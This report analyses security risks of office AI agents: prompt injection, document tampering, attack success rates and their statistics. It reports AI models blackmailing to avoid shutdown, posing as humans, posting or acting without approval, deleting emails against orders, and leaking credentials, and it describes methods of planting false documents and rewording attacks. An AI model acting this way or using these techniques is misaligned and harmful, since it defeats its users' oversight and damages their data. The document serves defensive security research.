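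Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), says that models from every major provider in the test showed some willingness to do such things. Anthropic attributes this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The evidence is that the models wrote out reasons for the blackmail before attempting it, although a model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain its behaviour.

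The main objection is that the scenarios were contrived, which Anthropic largely concedes. The researchers left the agent few other ways to avoid being shut down and put the compromising facts where it was bound to find them. A model might have taken the affair as a hint that the story called for blackmail. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing a part, though it isn't decisive, because the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group.

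The experiment shows that models could behave this way, but the 96% figure can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. It has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer attempt blackmail in this test. That is an improvement, but a model that recognises a well-known test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

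Two incidents from 2026 suggest that deception can still arise in other settings. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. In May they began making some edits from an account whose name looked almost identical to that of one of the wiki's administrators. In a separate security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents manipulated people using invented human identities. Neither case involved an office assistant or a threat to shut an agent down. But in both cases agents posed as people without having been manipulated by an attacker, and a test for blackmail would not reveal this behaviour.

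The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass on OpenClaw and gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card for about two weeks. When they asked it to report a pothole, it filed a complaint and also wrote to Fry's member of parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. Later Cass designed a mug and opened an online shop to sell it, although nobody had shown it how. Fry's team then told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory if it had sold nothing by nine the next morning. Cass sent many messages and posts, including an appeal to a newspaper's technology editor, but it sold no mugs.

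Cass could also be deceived. Fry joined its chat group from another phone as "George", an engineer Cass had been told not to share anything sensitive with. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass gave him its passwords and access keys and then posted them on a public website, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026). Cass may have been trying to save itself, as the headline assumes, or it may simply have followed a plausible request. One agent in a film made for a general audience is not enough evidence to tell which. The letter to the member of parliament is more relevant to most offices, because the agent wrote to an outsider in its user's name without anyone having threatened or tricked it.

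### What real organisations have seen

Phishing from internal accounts is already a problem without agents. Bethany and colleagues studied a university that had recently suffered an attack affecting seven accounts. The attackers wrote to senior staff, set up mailbox rules to hide their activity, and tried to divert payments to an overseas bank account. Dealing with the attack took more than 2,000 hours of work and cost an estimated $73,500.

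Attackers who phish from a stolen account rarely make full use of what they can read there. An earlier analysis of 113 million emails from 92 organisations, summarised by Bethany and colleagues, found that most of them sent generic messages. They still compromised further accounts. An agent could tailor each message in seconds, so tailoring may become normal even among attackers who would not have taken the time to do it themselves.

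There is no well-documented case yet of an outsider manipulating an office assistant to deceive its user's colleagues in a real company. The first real financial loss that *The Promptware Kill Chain* records happened outside an office, in November 2024, when someone talked Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, into handing over $47,000. Agents have misled staff by mistake, as when one posted false advice on an internal forum at Meta. But a deliberate case might be hard to recognise, because the message would come from a valid account, and an investigator who found no stolen password might well conclude that the employee had written it.

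## What happens when an agent alters the documents people rely on?

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which fails when the wrong people see information, from integrity, which fails when information becomes wrong. An agent can harm integrity without any information leaving the company, for example by entering a false price in a budget, dropping a condition from a contract or writing a summary that reverses what a meeting decided.

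Most research on prompt injection concerns integrity in a broad sense. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on attacks and classes 30 as attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability (people's ability to get the information or service they need). The 30 include any attack that diverts an agent from its task, so the count doesn't mean that researchers have studied document tampering closely.

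An altered document can go unnoticed for longer than a leak. A leak needs a way out, such as an email or a web request, which somebody can look for. A false figure replaces the true one in the same format, and the file's history attributes the change to someone who was entitled to make it. The history may still hold the old figure, but people rarely check it unless they already suspect a mistake. Meanwhile, anyone who reads the file can act on the wrong number.

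Deleted material is harder to notice than a leak but easier to notice than a changed figure. In February 2026 Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, described how an OpenClaw agent deleted her emails against clear instructions and ignored her commands to stop, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. She could see the deletions happening, but she might not have noticed if the agent had changed one date in one email.

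### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

In March 2026 Meta had a security incident that began with false information from an agent. The Information broke the story after seeing an internal incident report, and other outlets added details. The events ran as follows:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question.
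3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see it.
4. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. For almost two hours, company and user data lay open to employees who had no authority to see it.

Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled" (The Verge, *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026). A source said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* suggests this may have been luck.

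The agent gave wrong advice and showed it to the wrong audience, and an employee then followed the advice and changed Meta's systems. No attacker was involved. The agent did not need permission to make the change, because the employee had it. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

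Clayton argued that the agent had taken no technical action and had only posted something a human could have posted. She added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer said so and the employee's reply acknowledged it. In her view, the employee could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. The Verge points out that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it, though people give bad advice on work forums too. The footer doesn't help Meta's case much, since the employee read it and followed the advice anyway.

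The agent was probably not the only cause of the breach. According to Engadget, Meta mentioned further problems in its internal report but did not specify them. If one employee's mistaken change could expose so much data, Meta's systems may have been fragile before the agent posted anything.

### Changing the content of an expected action

Meta's agent took an action nobody had requested, which at least made it visible. An agent can also corrupt a document while performing only the actions its user requested. When an injection causes this, He and colleagues call it a data-flow attack. A control-flow attack, by contrast, adds a tool call the task doesn't need.

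Suppose the finance manager's assistant has to enter a price of $44 from a company called Supplier A:

| | Tools the agent uses | Price it enters | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | Edit the budget | $44 | Nothing |
| Extra call | Edit the budget, send an email | $44 | The budget goes to an outside address |
| Changed content | Edit the budget | $49 | Nothing |

Removing the assistant's mail tool would stop the extra email but not the false price. Asking the manager to approve the edit may not help either, since she expects an edit and would notice the false price only if she remembered or looked up the right one. Changing the content of an expected edit is therefore a good way to tamper with a document, because the attacker only has to influence a value in a document the agent is already going to change.

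An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction, as when a supplier states a false price. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents that work across many requests, gives the example of an agent that follows its user's plan exactly but transfers money to a bank account the attacker chose.

Tampering is hardest to notice when the agent also completes the user's task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes injection attacks that disrupt the original task from those that preserve it. If the finance manager receives an updated budget and the note she asked for, she has little reason to investigate. The paper also distinguishes attacks that arrive through trusted sources from those that arrive through untrusted ones. A system that restricts what outside email can influence may not restrict a colleague's message or an internal file in the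 same way. That gap matters for budgets and forecasts, because the people with most to gain from a particular figure often work for the company.

### One false price in the budget

Suppose the company buys 10,000 units a year from Supplier A, which has just raised its price to $44. A rival, Supplier B, offers $46. Text planted in one of the emails leads the assistant to enter A's new price as $49. The budget now shows an annual cost of $490,000 instead of $440,000, and B's offer of $460,000 looks like a saving.

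Several people use that line:

- The finance manager sees costs $50,000 higher than they really are and postpones hiring an analyst.
- The purchasing manager switches to Supplier B, which costs the company $20,000 a year more than staying with A.
- The head of operations asks her own assistant for a cost forecast. It retrieves the budget and puts $490,000 on a slide.
- An assistant preparing papers for the board retrieves both the budget and the slide. They agree, so the figure appears to have two sources.

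If the finance manager finds the error a week later and corrects the budget, the slide and the board paper will still show the wrong figure. The contract with Supplier B will be harder to reverse than the figure. Another assistant may also retrieve the slide or the board paper next month and copy the wrong figure into a new document.

Delegated permission makes the error harder to detect, because an assistant can open only what its user can open. Supplier A's email, with the true price, is in the finance manager's mailbox, so her colleagues' assistants can find only the budget, the slide and the board paper, which repeat the wrong figure. The more often agents repeat that figure, the better supported it looks.

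### Planted reports in a company's files

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested a similar chain on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker was an employee who could put a document on the company's shared drive but could not open or change everyone else's files. In their invented company, a regional manager named Alice writes a report showing that jacket sales are rising. Eve, a saleswoman who works under Alice, adds a report that falsely describes sales as falling and recommends shutting them down in the region. Bob, an executive, then asks Copilot how sales are going.

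With only the false report added, Copilot described and linked to both reports, so Bob could see that they conflicted. When Eve added text telling Copilot to rely on her report alone, it left out Alice's. Other added text made Copilot omit the citation, so Bob could not see whose report he was reading. When the added text presented the material as confidential, Copilot refused to answer any questions about the subject, even though Alice's report was still available.

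RoyChowdhury and colleagues also measured how long the attacks took to work. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one false one, Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 false documents, it took 406 seconds. After Eve deleted her report, Copilot went on using it for about 42 seconds and gave a link that no longer worked. Microsoft's search index needed time to catch up with the drive. A delay of under a minute would seldom matter by itself, but the false information can survive in other documents:

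1. Copilot gives Bob the false figures.
2. Bob, who trusts them, writes a new document using Copilot's answer.
3. Eve deletes her original report.
4. Copilot retrieves Bob's document when someone else asks about sales.

The false claim now comes from an executive, and the document that could expose Eve is gone. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report successfully combining two of their attacks this way.

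The researchers measured how quickly the attacks took effect but not how often they worked. In the answers they reproduce, Copilot combines Alice's real revenue figures with Eve's false percentage falls, and the paper doesn't explain why. Copilot may have mixed the two reports, or the transcripts may contain errors. Microsoft has changed Copilot a great deal since 2024, so the experiment is better evidence of how this kind of tampering works than of how vulnerable Copilot is now.

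Later researchers have studied the situation in which Eve failed, where a false document has to compete with a true one. *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write short false passages, which the attacker hides in an otherwise harmless document. It notes that such attacks exploit the trust people place in answers that cite a source. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses only one planted document for each question the attacker wants to influence. The document tells a story in which the accepted answer has changed and several sources now agree on the new one.

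*PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack on systems that try to resolve conflicts between the documents they retrieve. The attack presents a false claim as an update. The experiments used public question sets, not company files. In their ethics statement, the researchers warn that people could use the technique to manipulate private document collections, so they withheld their full prompts and most of their false documents.

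These newer methods seem well suited to offices, where documents constantly replace one another. A message saying that a revised price list supersedes last month's is usually true. An agent that ignored all such messages would keep using old prices, but if it believed them all, anyone with access to the drive could change the budget. The agent needs to know whether the person who revised the prices had the authority to do so, and it can't tell that from the text alone.

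### Errors that nobody planted

An agent can also damage a document while trying to follow a harmless request. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on editing tasks from 52 professional fields, including accounting, programming and music notation. They work at Microsoft Research, so commercial interest is less of a concern, as with Fu and colleagues' test.

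Checking a long series of edits by hand would be slow, so they used tasks that can be undone. In one, the model receives the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and splits them into separate files by type of expense. In the next step, it merges the files back into one, in date order. If $s$ is the original document, $\sigma$ the edit and $\sigma^{-1}$ the instruction that reverses it, the model produces

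$$\hat{s} = \sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s))$$

and a perfect model would return $\hat{s} = s$. The score is the similarity between the two, as measured by a program written for that type of document. The program ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g, but penalises a changed quantity. Each test repeated this for ten pairs of edits, or 20 edits in all, and nobody corrected the document along the way.

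| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. Models completed some pairs of edits almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair. Drops of at least 10 points, listed in the table as serious errors, accounted for roughly 80% of the total loss. A user who checks the first few edits and finds no errors could therefore start trusting the model just before it damages the document.

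Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. This could make a better model's mistakes harder to find. An accountant may notice that 40 entries are missing from a ledger, but the ledger will look complete if those entries are there with plausible but wrong amounts.

When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools to read and write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools were basic, and a commercial product might use better ones. Scores were also lower on longer documents, with GPT-5.4 finishing at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

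The 25% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the numbers in an office budget would be wrong. The tasks called for substantial changes to a whole document, and models did much worse at splitting, merging and sorting into categories than at small local changes, which are closer to updating two prices. Also, few companies would let an agent make 20 edits without anyone checking the result. However, models did poorly on earnings statements, which are closer to the finance manager's work than the Python programs on which most of them did well.

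Current models are probably better, since OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 on this test in 16 months and the newest models it covered date from early 2026. Later tests suggest that the problem remains. In *DocOps* (2026), published in July, agents edited files in their ordinary formats and did substantially worse on longer tasks, where they had to keep track of earlier changes and preserve the document's structure. *WordEval* (2026), from November, tests edits to Word documents and warns that checking the visible text or a screenshot misses some failures. For example, an agent may replace an automatic cross-reference with ordinary text, which looks right but will be wrong after the next revision.

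### Correct work and a false complaint

Even if an agent enters the right price, someone may later persuade it to change the entry. A supplier or colleague could write that the budget is wrong, perhaps honestly, and leave the agent to decide what to do. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks to test how agents respond to such complaints. The tasks involved computer files and services rather than office documents, but the situation is similar.

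Every scored run began with work that the researchers had verified as correct. The agent could find evidence in its files explaining why the work had been done that way. The agent then received a false complaint blaming the work for a later problem. The facts needed to settle the matter were in an outside system the agent couldn't reach, and the complaint didn't specify a remedy. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed events that depended on the work and counted how many now failed.

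Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, the lowest rate among the 14 models. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model. In one task, a senior colleague blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the certificate for encrypted connections and that there was no replacement, but removed it. Three other models given the same evidence kept the certificate and asked its provider to check.

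Weaker models tended to accept the blame and make the harmful change. Better models damaged work less often, but when they did, they had often already found and cited evidence supporting the work. The source of the complaint also mattered. When it was in the project's own background files, agents accepted it and made a destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Complaints from someone in authority did more damage than those that relied on urgency or supposed evidence.

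Agents in these tests could act without asking a person to confirm each step. The researchers tested only false complaints, so an agent that refused every request for a correction would have had a perfect score, even though a useful assistant has to fix real mistakes. When Mao and colleagues gave two of the models a written rule to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%.

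This means an attacker might still be able to manipulate the finance manager's assistant after it updates the budget. A supplier could wait until the correct price is in the document and then complain about it. If the assistant can edit the budget but can't check the supplier's records, it is in much the same position as the agents in the experiment.

### How readily people act on AI advice

A false figure does most of its harm when somebody uses it, so the damage depends partly on how often people reject bad information from an AI. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants followed the wrong advice in most cases, rejecting it between 35.4% and 43.8% of the time, depending on how the interface presented it.

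Participants also overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials, and in about two-thirds of those the AI had been right. Interfaces that gave more information made people follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject more correct figures along with the false ones.

Bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that when an AI gave misleading recommendations, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0% among non-experts judging art and from 51.0% to 43.9% among professionals doing a dermatology task. Professional knowledge may explain the smaller fall, but the two groups also did different tasks, so the comparison can't establish that.

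Another test did not find this harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people difficult questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. But they got only about a fifth of those questions right without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The result therefore offers little reassurance about a finance team that would normally get its prices right.

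All three experiments gave people advice and measured how they judged it. Someone who opens a shared budget isn't usually looking for advice and may not know that an agent entered one of the numbers. Staff might still notice a bad figure because they know the business better than a participant knows an unfamiliar test question. The purchasing manager may remember that Supplier A has never charged more than $45. A new colleague, or an assistant working from the budget alone, would have no such memory to check the figure against.

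## How often do the attacks succeed?

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless we know the agent's task, the attacker's goal and the number of attempts. Researchers control these factors by building a simulated office, giving an agent work to do there and planting the attacker's text in what it will read.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes four settings. Workspace has email, a calendar and a cloud drive, and Slack has team chat, web pages and files. The other two cover travel booking and banking.

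Every test combines a user task with a planted goal. The user might ask how many appointments she has today, while planted text tells the agent to email a security code to the attacker. Workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 planted goals, for 240 combinations, and Slack has 21 and 5, for 105. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to judge the results because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

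The attack success rate is the share of combinations in which the agent achieves the planted goal. Usefulness under attack is the share in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The two don't add up to 100%, because an agent can resist the attacker and still fail its user:

| What the agent does | Attack succeeds? | Useful under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the appointments and ignores the planted text | No | Yes |
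| Counts the appointments and sends the code | Yes | No |
| Sends the code and forgets the appointments | Yes | No |
| Stops and returns nothing | No | No |

The scores from 2024 are now out of date. The best models solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. With the most effective single attack wording, GPT-4o achieved the planted goal in 47.7% of all combinations, and in 92% of those in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. Most models' usefulness fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. More capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones tried to follow the planted instructions but couldn't complete them.

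The method still matters because later tests share some of its limits. Debenedetti and colleagues knew which tool calls each task required and planted the text where the agent would find it. Their rates therefore leave out the retrieval step, where Chang and colleagues found that plain instructions usually fail. The 240 Workspace combinations also use only six planted goals. A model that always carried out one of these goals and never the other five would score 17%, the same as a model that carried out each goal one time in six.

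AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers can also test whether the agent can carry out each planted goal when it comes as an ordinary request from its user. If it can't, then failing to carry out the same goal for an attacker doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

### The same leak in different words

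A test with fixed wordings measures resistance to those wordings, and a small change in wording can make a large difference to how often an attack succeeds. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim gave agents a made-up access token and asked them to summarise a web page. The agents were told to send the token only to one trusted address, and each attack was meant to make them send it elsewhere. The researchers ran each test with a clean page and with a poisoned one, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the token secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

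The first tests used ten kinds of overt attack, such as a direct order or a claim that a newer policy applied. GPT-4o resisted all 200 attempts. Later tests used rewritten versions of one of these attacks, in which the same leak looked like a routine part of the work or the attacker's address looked like a trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in every run with two of these versions.

| Model | Overt attacks | Reworded attacks |
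|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 26% | 27.5% |

The last column averages over all the reworded versions, so GPT-4o's figure is 40% even though some versions always worked. Which versions worked also varied by model. One that worked every time on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o-mini.

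Ordering GPT-4o to keep the token confidential made little difference. It leaked the token in 31.9% of reworded attacks with the order and 38.1% without, a smaller gap than the one between two runs of an identical set-up. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model mistook the planted text for part of its task, so confidentiality was hardly an issue, and that it wasn't being persuaded to drop a refusal. This fits the argument by Ye and colleagues that models resist by recognising familiar attacks.

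The paper's most striking figure is that an attacker who tries three wordings succeeds about 96% of the time. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one of the two strongest versions and ran each ten times against GPT-4o. On average the paraphrases succeeded 52% of the time. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.52)^3 \approx 0.89$$

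which is 89%, not 96%. The difference arises because the paper's attacker picks three different wordings from the five, and the wordings were very unequal. Success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0% reproduce the average, the spread and every other figure the paper gives for this set. There are ten ways to choose three wordings out of five, and nine of them include at least one that always works. The tenth consists of the 60% wording and the two useless ones, and fails 40% of the time. The overall chance of failure is therefore $0.1 \times 0.4$, or 4%.

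The 96% comes from five sentences that two researchers wrote, each tested ten times, so it isn't a general rate for attackers who make three attempts. The other strong version did much worse when the researchers paraphrased it. One of its five wordings worked 70% of the time and the other four never worked, for an average of 14%. An attacker who picked three of the five at random would succeed only 42% of the time. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 attacks from scratch around new pretexts, all 130 runs failed. Adapting a text that already worked was far easier, which suggests that one successful text in circulation could be more useful to attackers than general knowledge of the method.

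The models are old, the agent took only one step, and it was protecting a token instead of office correspondence. Rahman and Kim also tried some of the attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none of 48 valid attempts succeeded. They don't know why. OpenAI may have been running a different model behind the product or filtering the pages, and the test let the attacker get data out only through the on-screen reply. A success rate measured on a model alone can be a poor guide to the product that a company buys.

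### OpenClaw and its relatives

Not all newer models did better when researchers tested them inside complete agents. In June, Niu, Qu and colleagues tested OpenClaw and two variants (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, 2026). NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, runs the agent's tools under a separate user account. SeClaw adds more defences and drops some risky features. The researchers ran each agent with five models on 406 tasks, using fake credentials and a simulated version of Google Workspace.

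In 100 of these tasks, an honest user asks the agent to read a file, email or document that contains planted instructions. The instructions have one of five aims, with 20 tasks for each: reversing a decision the document records, sending a reply that the user only wanted drafted, acting on the wrong file, following the wrong branch of an "if" instruction, and putting passwords into an outgoing message. Most of these actions would do damage in an office without any data leaving it.

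In another 22 tasks, the user asks the agent to send an email, upload a file, add a spreadsheet row or create a document in Google Workspace, using material that contains credentials in plain text. No outsider is involved, so these tasks measure the agent's judgement, as in Cyberhaven's experiment, where 87 of 100 runs leaked. The table gives each model's rate for the whole group of 146 tasks about credentials crossing a boundary, which includes these 22.

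| Model | Injection: OpenClaw | Injection: NemoClaw | Injection: SeClaw | Crossing a boundary: OpenClaw | Crossing a boundary: SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% | 60.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% | 67.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% | 44.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% | 32.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% | 8.2% | 17.1% |

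On OpenClaw, four of the five models followed the planted instructions in more than half of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed them in 17 of 100 tasks, which is much better but still a lot for an assistant that reads mail from strangers. With only 100 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 26%, so the model's rise to 23% on SeClaw may be chance. GPT-5.4's fall from 61% to 26% is too large to be chance.

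SeClaw, the platform that protected the GPT models, made Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to attack. Niu and colleagues suggest that SeClaw's more rigid tools led Gemini to fill in required fields with real credentials that it had previously left out. That could explain the leaks, but it is less clear why more rigid tools would make the model reverse a decision or act on the wrong file.

For the tasks about crossing a boundary, the result also depends on the measure used. When Niu and colleagues moved Opus 4.6 from OpenClaw to SeClaw, its attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 17.1%, but its security score, which gives more weight to the more dangerous credentials, improved from 0.67 to 0.94 out of 1. A company choosing between the two platforms for this model would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure it used. An agent may leak one password and hide another, and the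 attack success rate has to count that mixed result as either a success or a failure.

### What developers report for newer models

Developers' own figures are mostly far lower. The ones below date from June to August 2026, so they predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the models that led the field by December.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
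| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 2.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Instructions hidden in material from tools | 2.94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 3.77% |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system card, as summarised by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The GPT-5.6 figures are OpenAI's, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI also tested direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. Sol failed in about 0.05% of these, and its failure rate for hidden instructions was about 75 times as high. A headline about resistance to "prompt injection" may therefore refer to direct attacks, which matter least for an agent with access to a mailbox.

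Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models differently, so the table does not show that Fable 5 is nine times safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figure is for coding, while OpenAI's averages cover several environments, where hidden instructions can reach a model through email, web pages, files, code or other tools. The attackers also differed. For its direct attacks, OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses. A better attacker succeeds more often against the same model, so a developer that tests its models harder may publish a higher rate.

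The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios that anyone broke within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is very hard to manipulate. Gray Swan measured its 2.0% for Opus 5 with attackers allowed 15 attempts.

An outside benchmark removes some of these differences because every model faces the same attacks. In its June system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but the model scored between two of its predecessors on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests.

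Anthropic publishes results under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, they are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A Mythos score is good evidence of how the underlying model handles planted text, but weaker evidence about any extra software around Fable.

A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. The security company Reco found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores in its tests. Opus usually explained what was suspicious and declined, while Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus. In AgentDojo's terms, an empty response falls in the last row of the outcome table, where neither the attacker nor the user gets anything. A sender who couldn't steal the finance manager's files might still be able to stop her assistant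 from summarising her mail.

OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to injection tests, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and an office contains many situations that no test includes.

### From one message to five hundred

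Even a low rate can be too high for an attacker who sends a lot of messages. If each planted message succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ messages is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each message has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 500 has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. At a success rate of 0.1% per message, the chance is still 39%. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 5%, the success rate per message would have to be about one in ten thousand, far below any of the published figures above.

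$n$ counts only malicious messages, which are a small part of anyone's mail. The 500 might go to one mailbox or to 500 employees of the same company. The calculation assumes that the agent reads every one of them. If retrieval picked up only one planted message in ten, a success rate of 1% would fall to 0.1% per message sent, and the chance of at least one success would fall from 99.3% to 39%.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. Suppose that one planted text in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but if an attacker sends 500 copies of one text, there is a 1% chance that they all succeed, and otherwise none do. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 99.3%. The expected number of successes is five in both cases, but the company now faces a small chance of a disaster across its whole staff instead of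 a near certainty of a few incidents. Since colleagues often use the same assistant with the same settings, this example may be closer to the truth for a mass mailing.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase the success rate. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after only eight attempts. Presumably the attacks succeeded immediately in some test situations and failed in others however often they were repeated.

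Rahman and Kim's 96% is higher than the 89% expected from independent attempts because their attacker never repeats a wording that has just failed. Attackers who can see the outcome may do better still by adjusting each message to the last result. But an outsider who writes to a company often can't see the outcome, since a failed injection usually produces no reply. The company may also block the sender after a few suspicious messages, and a vendor that hears of a working attack can block it for every customer at once.

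The formula therefore shows why small percentages can be misleading, but it can't be used to predict how many incidents a company will have without data on how often people actually send such messages.

### Few attacks, or few discoveries?

Criminals attack agents. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious Skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, and more than 130 security flaws disclosed in OpenClaw in 2026 alone. The Skills are better evidence of attacks, because somebody had to write and upload each one, whereas a disclosed flaw may never have been used. But a Skill has to be installed, by a person or by the agent itself, and it can contain ordinary malicious code. The count therefore shows that criminals are interested in agents, but not how many of them send planted text to office mailboxes.

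Very few victims of that second kind of attack are known. Neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak has any known victims, and the clearest financial loss, Freysa's $47,000, did not involve an office. Rahman and Kim note that OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, puts prompt injection first on its 2026 list for language models. Because the list ranks risks, it can't be used as a count of attacks.

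One explanation is that few people have tried. Ordinary phishing still works, and it doesn't require the attacker to know which assistant a company uses or what its staff will ask. Bethany and colleagues noted that even attackers who have taken over a mailbox mostly send generic messages. An injection that works today may also stop working after the vendor's next update. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, which also supports this explanation.

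The other explanation is that victims don't find out. The EchoLeak email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, and an agent that sends a file does so from a valid account. Companies do miss other kinds of leaks, such as the public screenshots that Glow found. This may partly explain the contrast with ClawHub, since anyone can download and scan the Skills in a public marketplace, but nobody outside a company can search its mail for planted text. Niu and colleagues could count leaks because they gave each fake credential a unique marker and searched nine kinds of output for it, but most office documents have no such marker.

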